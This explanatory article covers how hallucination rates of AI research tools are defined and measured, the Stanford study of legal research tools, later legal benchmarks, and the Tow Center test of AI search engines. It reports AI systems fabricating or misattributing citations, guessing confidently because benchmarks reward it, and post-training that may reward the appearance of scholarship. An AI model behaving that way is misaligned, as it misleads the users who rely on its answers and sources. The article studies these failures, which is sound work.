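# Hallucination rates of AI research tools and how they vary across tasks

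## What counts as a hallucination in a tool that cites sources

An AI research tool looks up sources and answers a question in prose, citing what it found. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. Some tools search the open web, and others search a closed collection, such as a database of court decisions or journal articles. A search-augmented model can run web searches while it answers a single query. A deep research agent searches and reads over many steps, then writes a long cited report.

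Citations let a reader check a tool's answer, but some point to works that do not exist. More often, the work is real but does not support the sentence that cites it. People call both failures "hallucination", which Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses for output that looks plausible but contains fabricated or inaccurate information. Because the term covers such different failures, two studies of the same tool can report very different rates depending on which failures they count.

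### From question to cited answer

Most research tools use some form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first fetches documents and a language model then writes its answer from them. For example, someone might ask whether a certain migraine drug works in teenagers.

The tool first turns the question into search queries. If the question is about teenagers but the queries omit that word, everything that follows will be about adults, and the answer may still read well.

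The next step is retrieval. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common set-up, in which the system divides its source texts into passages and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages on similar subjects close together. The system then fetches the passages nearest to the query. Nearness depends on topic, so a passage reporting that the drug failed in teenagers may be as close as one reporting that it worked. The trial that would settle the question may not be in the collection.

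The system then selects a few results to work from. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system had selected a real page that contained the claim, but the page was a joke.

In the writing step, the model composes sentences from the selected passages and from what it absorbed in training, and it may not keep the two apart. It can also turn a trial's finding of "a reduction that did not reach statistical significance" into "reduces attacks". Finally, the tool attaches citations. Some systems have the model write source numbers as it goes, which ordinary software converts into links, while others write the text first and then look for matching sources. With either method, a sentence can end up next to the wrong source, or a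 sentence with three claims can have a single link to a page that covers only one of them.

### Missing sources, wrong details and missing support

A fabricated reference cites a work, case or page that does not exist. An unsupported citation cites a real source that does not back the claim attached to it. Some researchers call these reference failures and content failures. An intermediate case is a citation to a real article with incorrect details, such as the wrong year or a missing author.

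*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) distinguishes wrong details from fabrication by which work the faulty reference identifies. A wrong year is an ordinary error if the reference still identifies the intended work, but a fabrication if it now identifies a different real work. Naboulsi concedes that this is the part of the scheme most easily criticized as arbitrary. Some such rule is unavoidable, though, and a stricter one will produce a higher fabrication rate from the same references.

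All of these errors differ from saying something false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues show why with an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025). A model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. The reply is wrong according to the passage but right about the real world. They propose that anyone reporting hallucinations should first specify what counts as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

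*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between hallucination and factuality. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 which city last hosted the Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, the answer is out of date. By the paper's definition it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. For a research tool, the nearest equivalent is a false claim that is supported by the outdated page it cites. A true claim can also have an unsupported citation, for example a link to a page that never mentions the subject, because the reader cannot confirm the claim there.

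Search helps much more with fabricated references than with unsupported ones. A model working from memory has to compose the title, authors and year word by word, and a plausible reference is easier to produce than a correct one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) find this failure a little surprising, since publications tend to be mentioned in many places and should be well represented in training data. They explain that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. When the software copies a title and address from a search result, the model no longer has to recall them. Fabrication then happens mostly when the model still writes its own references or garbles the ones it was given.

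A cited source can exist without supporting the answer. According to Liu and colleagues, retrieval changes the information available to a model, but the model can still misinterpret it or fail to reconcile conflicting sources. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt. If the answer linked to that document, the citation would pass a check that the source exists, even though the source contradicts the answer. Real tools also have this problem. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) checked medical answers against their sources. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not ensure fully supported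 answers, even for models with retrieval.

### The rate as a fraction

A hallucination rate is a fraction:

hallucination rate = units judged fabricated or unsupported ÷ all units counted

A hallucination rate can be measured per answer, per claim or per citation. Testers must also decide how to treat abstentions, in which the model says it does not know or declines to answer.

Suppose a tool receives 100 questions and declines 20 of them. Its 80 answers contain five claims each, or 400 in total. Of these claims, 300 have one citation and 100 have two, which makes 500 citations. Graders find 40 bad citations, of which 5 are fabricated and 35 are unsupported. Ten of the bad citations share a claim with a good one, so those claims still have support. The other 30 each leave a claim without any support. The 40 bad citations appear in 24 of the answers.

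| What the graders count | Bad units | Units counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a bad citation, out of answers given | 24 | 80 | 30% |
| Answers with a bad citation, out of questions asked | 24 | 100 | 24% |
| Bad citations | 40 | 500 | 8% |
| Claims without any supporting citation | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| Fabricated references only, out of citations | 5 | 500 | 1% |

A company could advertise 1% and a critic could report 30%, and neither would have miscounted.

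Rates per answer also rise with answer length. If each claim independently has a 7.5% chance of lacking support, an answer with five claims has about a 32% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.925⁵), and a report with fifty claims has a 98% chance. Per-answer rates for short replies and long reports are therefore not comparable, even if the tools have the same error rate per claim. Rates per claim depend on how the evaluator divides the text. For example, "a 2019 trial of 120 teenagers found fewer attacks" could count as one claim or four, and Liu and colleagues treat that division as a design choice the evaluator has to make and disclose.

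Abstentions can lower the hallucination rate per question without making the answers more reliable. Suppose a tool is asked 100 questions and answers 80, 24 of them badly. Its developer then makes it more cautious, and it declines 40 more questions, of which 12 would have produced a bad answer and 28 a good one. It now gives 40 answers, 12 of them bad. The rate has halved from 24% to 12% of questions asked, but it is still 30% of answers given. A user who gets an answer is no safer than before, and 28 good answers have been lost. This is why *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) pairs the share of questions answered with the risk of error among those answers. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, uses another denominator for answers from memory, which is the number of questions the model did not get right.

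*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of cases in which a model answered when it should have abstained. In one of its tests, which has 100 questions where abstaining is the only correct reply, a model without special instructions had a hallucination rate of 100%. This means the model answered every question, though its answers weren't necessarily all false.

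### Who does the checking, and how far to trust it

The natural way to check whether a cited source exists is to search a database for its title, case name or address. Proving that a source does not exist is harder, because indexes have gaps and titles have variants. Naboulsi needed questions about works that certainly did not exist, and used two filters to get them. The first searched four databases of papers and court decisions for titles within a few characters of the invented one. The second compared meanings and rejected any candidate too similar to one of the top five search hits. In a trial run on 30 known near-duplicates, the second filter caught all 30, but it also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were related yet distinct. Rejecting too much was safe for Naboulsi's purpose, but in a study that counts fabricated references, matching this loosely would let some of them pass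 as real.

Checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading both, which a lookup cannot do. Human experts do this best but slowly, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge receives the claim and the text of the cited page and returns a verdict, which may include a middle category for partial support. Researchers who use that category must also decide how to count it when calculating the rate.

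Judges' mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose that 8% of citations are bad, and that a judge catches 90% of the bad ones but also flags 5% of the good ones. The measured rate will be 0.9 × 8% + 0.05 × 92%, or 11.8%, and more than a third of the flagged citations will be good. Naboulsi's judge looked works up on the live web. Its searching got worse during the study and it began failing to confirm works that did exist, so the rates from that period are upper bounds. A judge that misses well-written errors would make the measured rate too low.

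To find out whether graders can be trusted, researchers have several of them grade the same items and measure agreement. The raw percentage flatters everyone. If two doctors each accept 90 citations out of 100, they would agree on 82 by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two doctors agree on 90 citations, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. This is much less impressive than "90% agreement", but it is fair because both doctors rejected only five of the 15 citations that at least one of them rejected. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two graders.

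In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, human experts rated the reliability of references from two chatbots, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.842 on ChatGPT's 45 references and 0.935 on DeepSeek's 268. When the chatbots acted as judges, DeepSeek's agreement with the experts' majority verdict reached 0.800, while ChatGPT's was 0.665 on its own references and 0.600 on DeepSeek's. A model can therefore come fairly close to expert opinion, but how close depends on the model. The experts were rating whether a source was reliable, so their high agreement does not show that they would also agree on whether a page supports a particular sentence.

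Even with perfect grading, a measured rate is uncertain because the test covers only a sample of questions. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For 24 bad answers out of 80, the interval is roughly 20% to 40%. With ten times as many answers and the same rate, it would be about 27% to 33%. Counting the 500 citations in the example instead of the 80 answers adds much less precision than the larger number suggests, because citations in the same answer tend to be wrong together.

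Rank correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. If five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one test and B, A, C, E, D on another, Spearman's version squares each model's change in rank and adds the squares, giving 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. The correlation is then 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8. This suggests strong agreement, but with only five models, a randomly shuffled order would do at least as well one time in fifteen. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the rates, so two tests can correlate perfectly even when rates are near 2% on one and near 40% on the other.

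### Does grading teach models to guess?

Grading also affects the models themselves, because developers train and choose them with test scores in mind. This effect is central to the explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes mostly from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so they can't be worked out from other examples. If the training text mentions a birthday only once, the model has little to learn it from. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should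 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model into an assistant, should teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should guess however small *p* is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds no clear answer.

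One proposed remedy is to include in each question an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and a warning that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a correct answer earns one point and the model has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9.

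The later version of the paper, in *Nature*, adds an experiment in which Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time. They tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer who selects on accuracy alone would reject it even though it prevents errors. When the questions stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

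That is good evidence about which systems a scoring rule favours, but weaker evidence that scoring rules caused the guessing, since nobody in the experiment retrained a model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Adding a moderate reward for abstaining during training cut wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

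Naboulsi compared citations from models before and after post-training. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in models that had only been pretrained. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect. A scoring model that used only surface features of citations, not whether the cited works existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, largely because it contained more citations. These results are consistent with the idea that training rewards the appearance of scholarship. But as Naboulsi acknowledges, the post-trained models may also have fabricated more because they are better at following instructions, and the prompt told them to cite. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could separate the two explanations.

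In reply to the incentive argument, Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining can prevent false statements, but point out that it does not correct a model's wrong picture of the situation. Their example is a software agent that has failed to detect the "Submit" button on a web page. If the agent is well calibrated, it will report that it is unsure how to proceed. This avoids a false statement, but the form still does not get submitted.

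The objection is stronger for research tools than that example suggests, because the agent at least detects that it is stuck. A model that has misread the migraine trial may be quite confident, and a penalty for wrong answers deters guessing only when confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues allow for this, since they list poor models as a separate source of error and warn that search is no panacea. Their argument accounts well for invented references, where the model has no information and answers anyway, but less well for unsupported citations, where the model had the right page open and got it wrong.

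## Legal research tools tested by Stanford and Yale researchers

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Later that year, the two dominant American legal research companies, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), began selling tools meant to avoid such errors. The tools used retrieval-augmented generation over the companies' own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

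Neither company published evidence for these claims, so Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They ran the tests in spring 2024, and both companies have since released newer products, so the figures are out of date. The arguments over how to count the errors also apply to newer tools.

### How the researchers tested the tools

The three tools searched different collections. Lexis+ AI searched LexisNexis's cases, statutes and commentary, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched Westlaw's cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw is a Thomson Reuters product, searched only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions without letting it search any documents.

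The researchers preregistered 202 questions, filing them with an outside registry before the test so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including bar exam problems and requests to explain a doctrine. Seventy had answers that depended on place or date, for example because regional appeals courts disagree or because the law had recently changed. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that pedestrians commit theft when they absorb sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

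Legally trained graders read every response. They first decided whether it was correct, and a single false statement, however minor, made it incorrect. If it was correct, they checked whether the cited sources supported its main points. Each response then received one of three grades:

- **Accurate:** correct, with sources that support the main points.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect, or correct but with a citation to a source that does not support the claim.
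- **Incomplete:** a refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct answer that leaves a main point without a citation.

If someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, a "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right, is accurate. The same answer is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and incomplete if it has no citation.

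The study's hallucination rate is the share of questions for which a tool gave a false statement or an unsupported citation. The graders did not check citations in incorrect answers, so the study cannot show what share of all citations lacked support.

To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 responses without seeing the original grades. The two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of the responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for material this difficult, but the grades still differed on about one response in seven, so a gap of two or three points between tools would be weak evidence that one is better.

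### Error rates by type of question

This table gives the share of questions in each group that produced a hallucinated response, calculated from the study's published counts.

| Type of question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or date (70) | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise (22) | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
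| Factual recall (30) | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |
| All questions (202) | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |

The tools' advantage over GPT-4 was largest on factual recall, where a database can supply a year or author that a model would otherwise have to produce from its training. The advantage was much smaller on other tasks and sometimes disappeared. Twenty of the general questions were about well-established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine of them, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none. Twenty questions are too few for a precise rate, but retrieval may add little when a model can already state a rule correctly without it.

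The comparison with GPT-4 is also flawed. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer, but gave the legal tools only the question. GPT-4 gave the fewest incomplete responses, and comparing the legal tools with its 43% hallucination rate may overstate how much they improved on it.

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 usually rejected the premise when a question contained a false one. The grading helped, because a reply that no relevant source could be found counted as correct on these questions but not on others. Practical Law's 5% hallucination rate is less impressive than it looks, because the tool gave a complete answer to only two of the 22 questions, and one of those was a hallucination.

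Two of Lexis+ AI's four errors in this group concerned Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. When the researchers asked for his notable opinions, the tool offered a real opinion by a different judge. The citation met the promise of being "hallucination-free" only in the narrow sense that its link led to a real case.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could infer why many answers went wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant material and misread it, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. In one answer, it cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had decided. In another, it attributed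 a defendant's promise to the court that had described it.

Magesh and colleagues also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the tool wrote the text first, added citations in a second pass and suppressed any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the citations that would have shown readers that the rules came from overruled cases.

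### Two verdicts on Ask Practical Law AI

Lexis+ AI and Practical Law each hallucinated on 34 of the 202 questions. But Practical Law gave incomplete answers to 128 questions, compared with 37 for Lexis+ AI, so the two tools were equally reliable only in how often they hallucinated.

| Result | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 131 | 85 | 40 | 98 |
| Incomplete | 37 | 51 | 128 | 17 |
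| Hallucinated | 34 | 66 | 34 | 87 |
| Hallucinated, out of all questions | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |
| Hallucinated, out of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% | 47% |

Practical Law gave 74 complete answers, and 34 of them (46%) contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 34 of its 165 complete answers (21%). Practical Law's hallucination rate therefore matches that of Lexis+ AI, the best tool in the study, when calculated over all questions, but it matches that of GPT-4 answering from memory when calculated over complete answers only. The 95% confidence interval for Practical Law's 46% rate is wide, from about 35% to 57%, but even the lower end is well above the rate for Lexis+ AI.

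The second rate is the relevant one for a lawyer deciding whether to trust an answer the tool has given. The first rate helps estimate how many bad answers a firm will receive if it sends all its questions to the tool. This rate counts a refusal as harmless, which is reasonable if the lawyer then looks for the answer elsewhere.

The 46% rate excludes "incomplete" responses, a category that includes correct answers with missing citations as well as refusals. Counting those correct answers would lower the rate, but probably only slightly, because the study's first version described nearly all of Practical Law's incomplete responses as refusals.

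LexisNexis publicized the results under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*. This is true when all questions are counted, since Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and the Thomson Reuters product 20%. Among complete answers, the accuracy rates were 79% and 54%, which makes the Lexis+ AI rate about one and a half times as high.

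### Thomson Reuters' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Practical Law but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters told LawSites, a legal technology news site, that the researchers had used Practical Law for work outside "its intended use" and that Westlaw's tool was the right one. One widely discussed example seemed to prove the point. Asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, Practical Law accepted the premise and, as Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) recounts, attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. She had in fact joined the majority. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which corrected the premise. (The Ginsburg question came from a trial run and does not count towards the study's figures.)

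The objection to the first version was fair, because a tool that searches how-to guides will fail on many questions about case law, and its low accuracy is little evidence of how well Westlaw's tool performs. The researchers replied that they had asked Thomson Reuters for access to Westlaw's tool three times and been refused. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* adds that the company had not released the tool to any academic institution, and criticises the researchers for not explaining this until page nine. That criticism of the presentation is reasonable, but Thomson Reuters can hardly blame the researchers for not testing a tool it had withheld from them.

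Thomson Reuters then granted access to Westlaw's tool, and the researchers ran their questions on it in late May. It answered many more questions than Practical Law and was accurate twice as often, but it also hallucinated on nearly twice as many questions. Among complete answers, the hallucination rates were almost the same, at 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Practical Law.

Thomson Reuters then replied that its internal testing showed accuracy of about 90%, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask. The published counts allow a partial check. The questions least like everyday research are probably those with false premises and those asking for simple facts. Without them, Westlaw's hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37%, and its accuracy is still only 45%.

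Customers may still ask easier questions than the ones that remain. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately made the test challenging and that their rate does not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask their tools. But Thomson Reuters did not publish the test behind its 90% figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether easier questions or more lenient grading produced it.

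Another criticism is of the strict grading. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog notes that an answer that makes five points and gets one wrong fails completely. This penalises long answers, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Of the complete answers from Lexis+ AI, 21% contained a hallucination. If Westlaw made errors at the same rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would contain one, because they were 1.6 times as long (1 − 0.79^1.6). The actual figure was 44%, so length explains a little under half of the gap between the two tools. Length cannot explain Practical Law's result, because its answers were the shortest, averaging 175 words.

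### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

LexisNexis objected mainly to the researchers' definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer told LawSites that they had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw product management, made a similar point in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferring the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

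The headline figures are easy to misread. Someone who hears that a legal tool hallucinates 17% of the time may picture invented cases, but most of the study's examples involve real ones. Reporting separate rates for fabricated references, unsupported citations and false statements would have prevented much of the argument over the study.

The narrow definition does not justify the advertising, though. Magesh and colleagues point out that under it, a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation decision, and still count as free of hallucinations. The companies also sold these tools as a way to save time on research, so an error that a lawyer can find only by reading the case matters at least as much as an invented case name.

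### Tests since 2024

LexisNexis upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers tested it, and told LawSites that the new version addressed many of the problems. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August. The 2024 rates may therefore be too high for the current tools, but confirming that would require a new test.

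Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), an independent benchmark the company published in October, put 200 questions on American law to ChatGPT, to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to a control group of lawyers. Half of each score depended on accuracy, which required a substantively correct answer "with no incorrect elements". According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four products scored within four points of each other, and all of them beat the lawyers. A vendor's press release on Business Wire gives accuracy scores of 80% for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers.

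The human comparison is valuable because the 2024 study had none. It shows that a perfect score is the wrong standard for judging a research tool. It does not show that lawyers fail as often as Westlaw's tool did, since the two tests used different questions and graders. Even at 80% accuracy, one answer in five is inaccurate, and *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the products struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions.

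The results also leave out the tools at the centre of the earlier dispute. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are all missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to make the industry's tools look better than they are.

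In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. The staff apparently prepared it after August 2025. LLRX quotes the court's finding that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a lawyer can get into trouble even when every citation leads to a real case.

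### A harder test of legal agents

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems that search and reason over many steps. Its September 2026 benchmark has 3,414 questions on Chinese law. The researchers ran 18 set-ups, most of which combined a general model with one of three procedures for planning and using legal search tools. An LLM judge then checked each complete run, including the intermediate reasoning, for 27 types of error. Some were legal, such as citing a statute that does not exist, and others were procedural, such as misreading a search result.

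The best set-up, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a procedure called ReAct, made at least one error in 89% of runs. This figure and the 2024 study's 17% to 33% measure different things, because the 89% counts an error anywhere in a run, even in a step the user never sees. The questions are also unusually hard, because the researchers kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had each failed it in all four attempts. And Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's newest model.

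Even so, the set-up behind the 89% figure made, on average, 28% of the types of legal error that could have occurred in a run, so its errors were not isolated slips. Zhou and colleagues also found that, averaged across the set-ups, 68% of runs with a correct final answer still contained a legal error. A test that checks only final answers would have passed those runs. These errors matter because a lawyer has to present the reasons to a court along with the conclusion. However, the exact percentages depend on the LLM judge, and errors in discarded reasoning do less harm than errors in the answer.

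### Error rates differ by jurisdiction

A tool's accuracy may differ between legal systems. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, removed any sign of location, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three leading models of late 2024 to answer each problem, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The paper describes no search tool, so the results concern what the models had learned in training. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual laws, and their agreement on the items they both graded had a kappa of 0.66.

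The summaries were wrong in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Major errors appeared in 24%, 37% and 46% of cases, respectively. The models invented a law in only 0.5% of responses. When they made errors, they usually cited the wrong provision of a real law or misdescribed the law.

Curran and colleagues suspect that the models had seen more text about the laws of larger places. Their Australian results fit this explanation. The models were wrong 39% of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and all 32 times they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, Sydney's state. But a comparison of three cities can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences. For example, California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may make it easier to cite.

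Abstentions affect the comparison between models here too. Google's Gemini replied in a quarter of cases that no written law applied, and the researchers counted those replies as free of hallucination. Counted that way, Gemini made errors in 53% of responses, slightly fewer than Anthropic's Claude at 56%. Among responses that cited a law, Gemini was wrong 71% of the time and Claude 56%. The cities rank in the same order on both measures.

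Search should narrow these gaps, because a model can read the tenancy law instead of recalling it, but the tool still has to find the law of the right jurisdiction. In the 2024 study, legal authority that did not apply, sometimes because it came from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 23% of those by Westlaw's tool.

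## AI search engines asked to identify news articles

Legal research tools search collections that their vendors maintain. General AI search engines, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT with search, work on the open web, where one story can appear on dozens of sites and some publishers try to block the engines. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of how well eight of these engines could trace a passage of news text to its source. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the engines answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. This figure applies only to identifying sources, a much narrower task than answering questions about the news.

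### How the Tow Center ran the test

The researchers chose 20 news publishers and drew ten articles at random from each. They picked an excerpt from each article by hand, making sure that an ordinary Google search for it returned the original within the first three results. They gave each excerpt to each engine and asked for the article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

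The researchers graded each answer on whether it correctly identified the article, the publisher and the web address. An answer with all three right was "correct", and one that gave only accurate details but left some out was "correct but incomplete". An answer that mixed right and wrong details was "partially incorrect", and one with all three wrong or missing was "completely incorrect". Replies that gave no information had a separate label. The researchers also recorded whether the publisher blocked the engine's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it. Publishers block crawlers through a file called robots.txt, which crawlers are expected to obey but has no legal force.

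The article describes the engines' results in different ways, so the entries below are not all directly comparable.

| Engine | Result on 200 excerpts |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37% answered incorrectly |
| Perplexity Pro (paid) | More right answers than Perplexity, and more wrong ones |
| ChatGPT Search | 67% answered incorrectly, none declined |
| DeepSeek Search | Wrong source credited for 58% |
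| Copilot | More declined than answered |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer |
| Grok 2 | Fewer right answers than Grok 3, and fewer wrong ones |
| Grok 3 (paid, beta) | 94% answered incorrectly, none declined |

Grok 3's 94% error rate includes many partly correct answers. A separate Columbia Journalism Review article on Grok reports that it identified the correct article for about 42 excerpts (21%) but gave a completely correct answer only five times. Since only about 12 of its answers were not labeled "incorrect", roughly 30 or more of those that were must have named the right article but given the wrong publisher or address. A single error rate doesn't distinguish these mistakes from failures to find the article.

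### Confident answers and paid versions

The engines rarely signalled doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 responses, so at least 119 of the wrong answers came without warning. Copilot was the only engine that declined more often than it answered incorrectly. Gemini sometimes declined only because the excerpt seemed to be about politics.

The paid engines, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more excerpts right than their free counterparts and also more wrong, which was possible because they declined to answer less often. Their higher error rates per query therefore do not show that a given answer from a paid engine is less reliable. Grok 3's error rate, however, is 94% both per query and per answer, because it never declined. Grok 3 is also a newer model than its free counterpart, so comparing the two provides little evidence about the effect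 of paying.

The researchers expected an engine to decline when a publisher blocked its crawler, since it was not allowed to read the article. The engines usually answered anyway. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) gives the counts for two engines. Of the 70 excerpts from publishers that blocked ChatGPT, it got three fully right, four partly right and 63 wrong. Gemini was given 100 such excerpts, declined 25 and got 73 at least partly wrong.

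Blocking accounts for only some of ChatGPT's errors. Of its 134 errors, 63 were on excerpts from publishers that blocked it, an error rate of 90%. The other 71 were on the 130 excerpts from publishers that allowed it access, an error rate of 55%.

### Broken links and copied articles

More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited a web address that was invented or broken. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages. The separate article on Grok reports 102 that returned a "404" message, perhaps because it leaves out other error pages. A reader who clicks on a dead link cannot tell whether the engine made up the address or the publisher moved the page. Other researchers have since distinguished the two in a systematic audit of invented web addresses. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's homepage instead, so the link worked but the reader still had to search for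 the article.

Some engines also cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated versions for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with that publisher. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News version of a *USA Today* article, even though *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. These are serious failures for publishers, who lose credit and visits, but they matter less to someone who only wants to check a quotation, since a faithful copy contains the same words.

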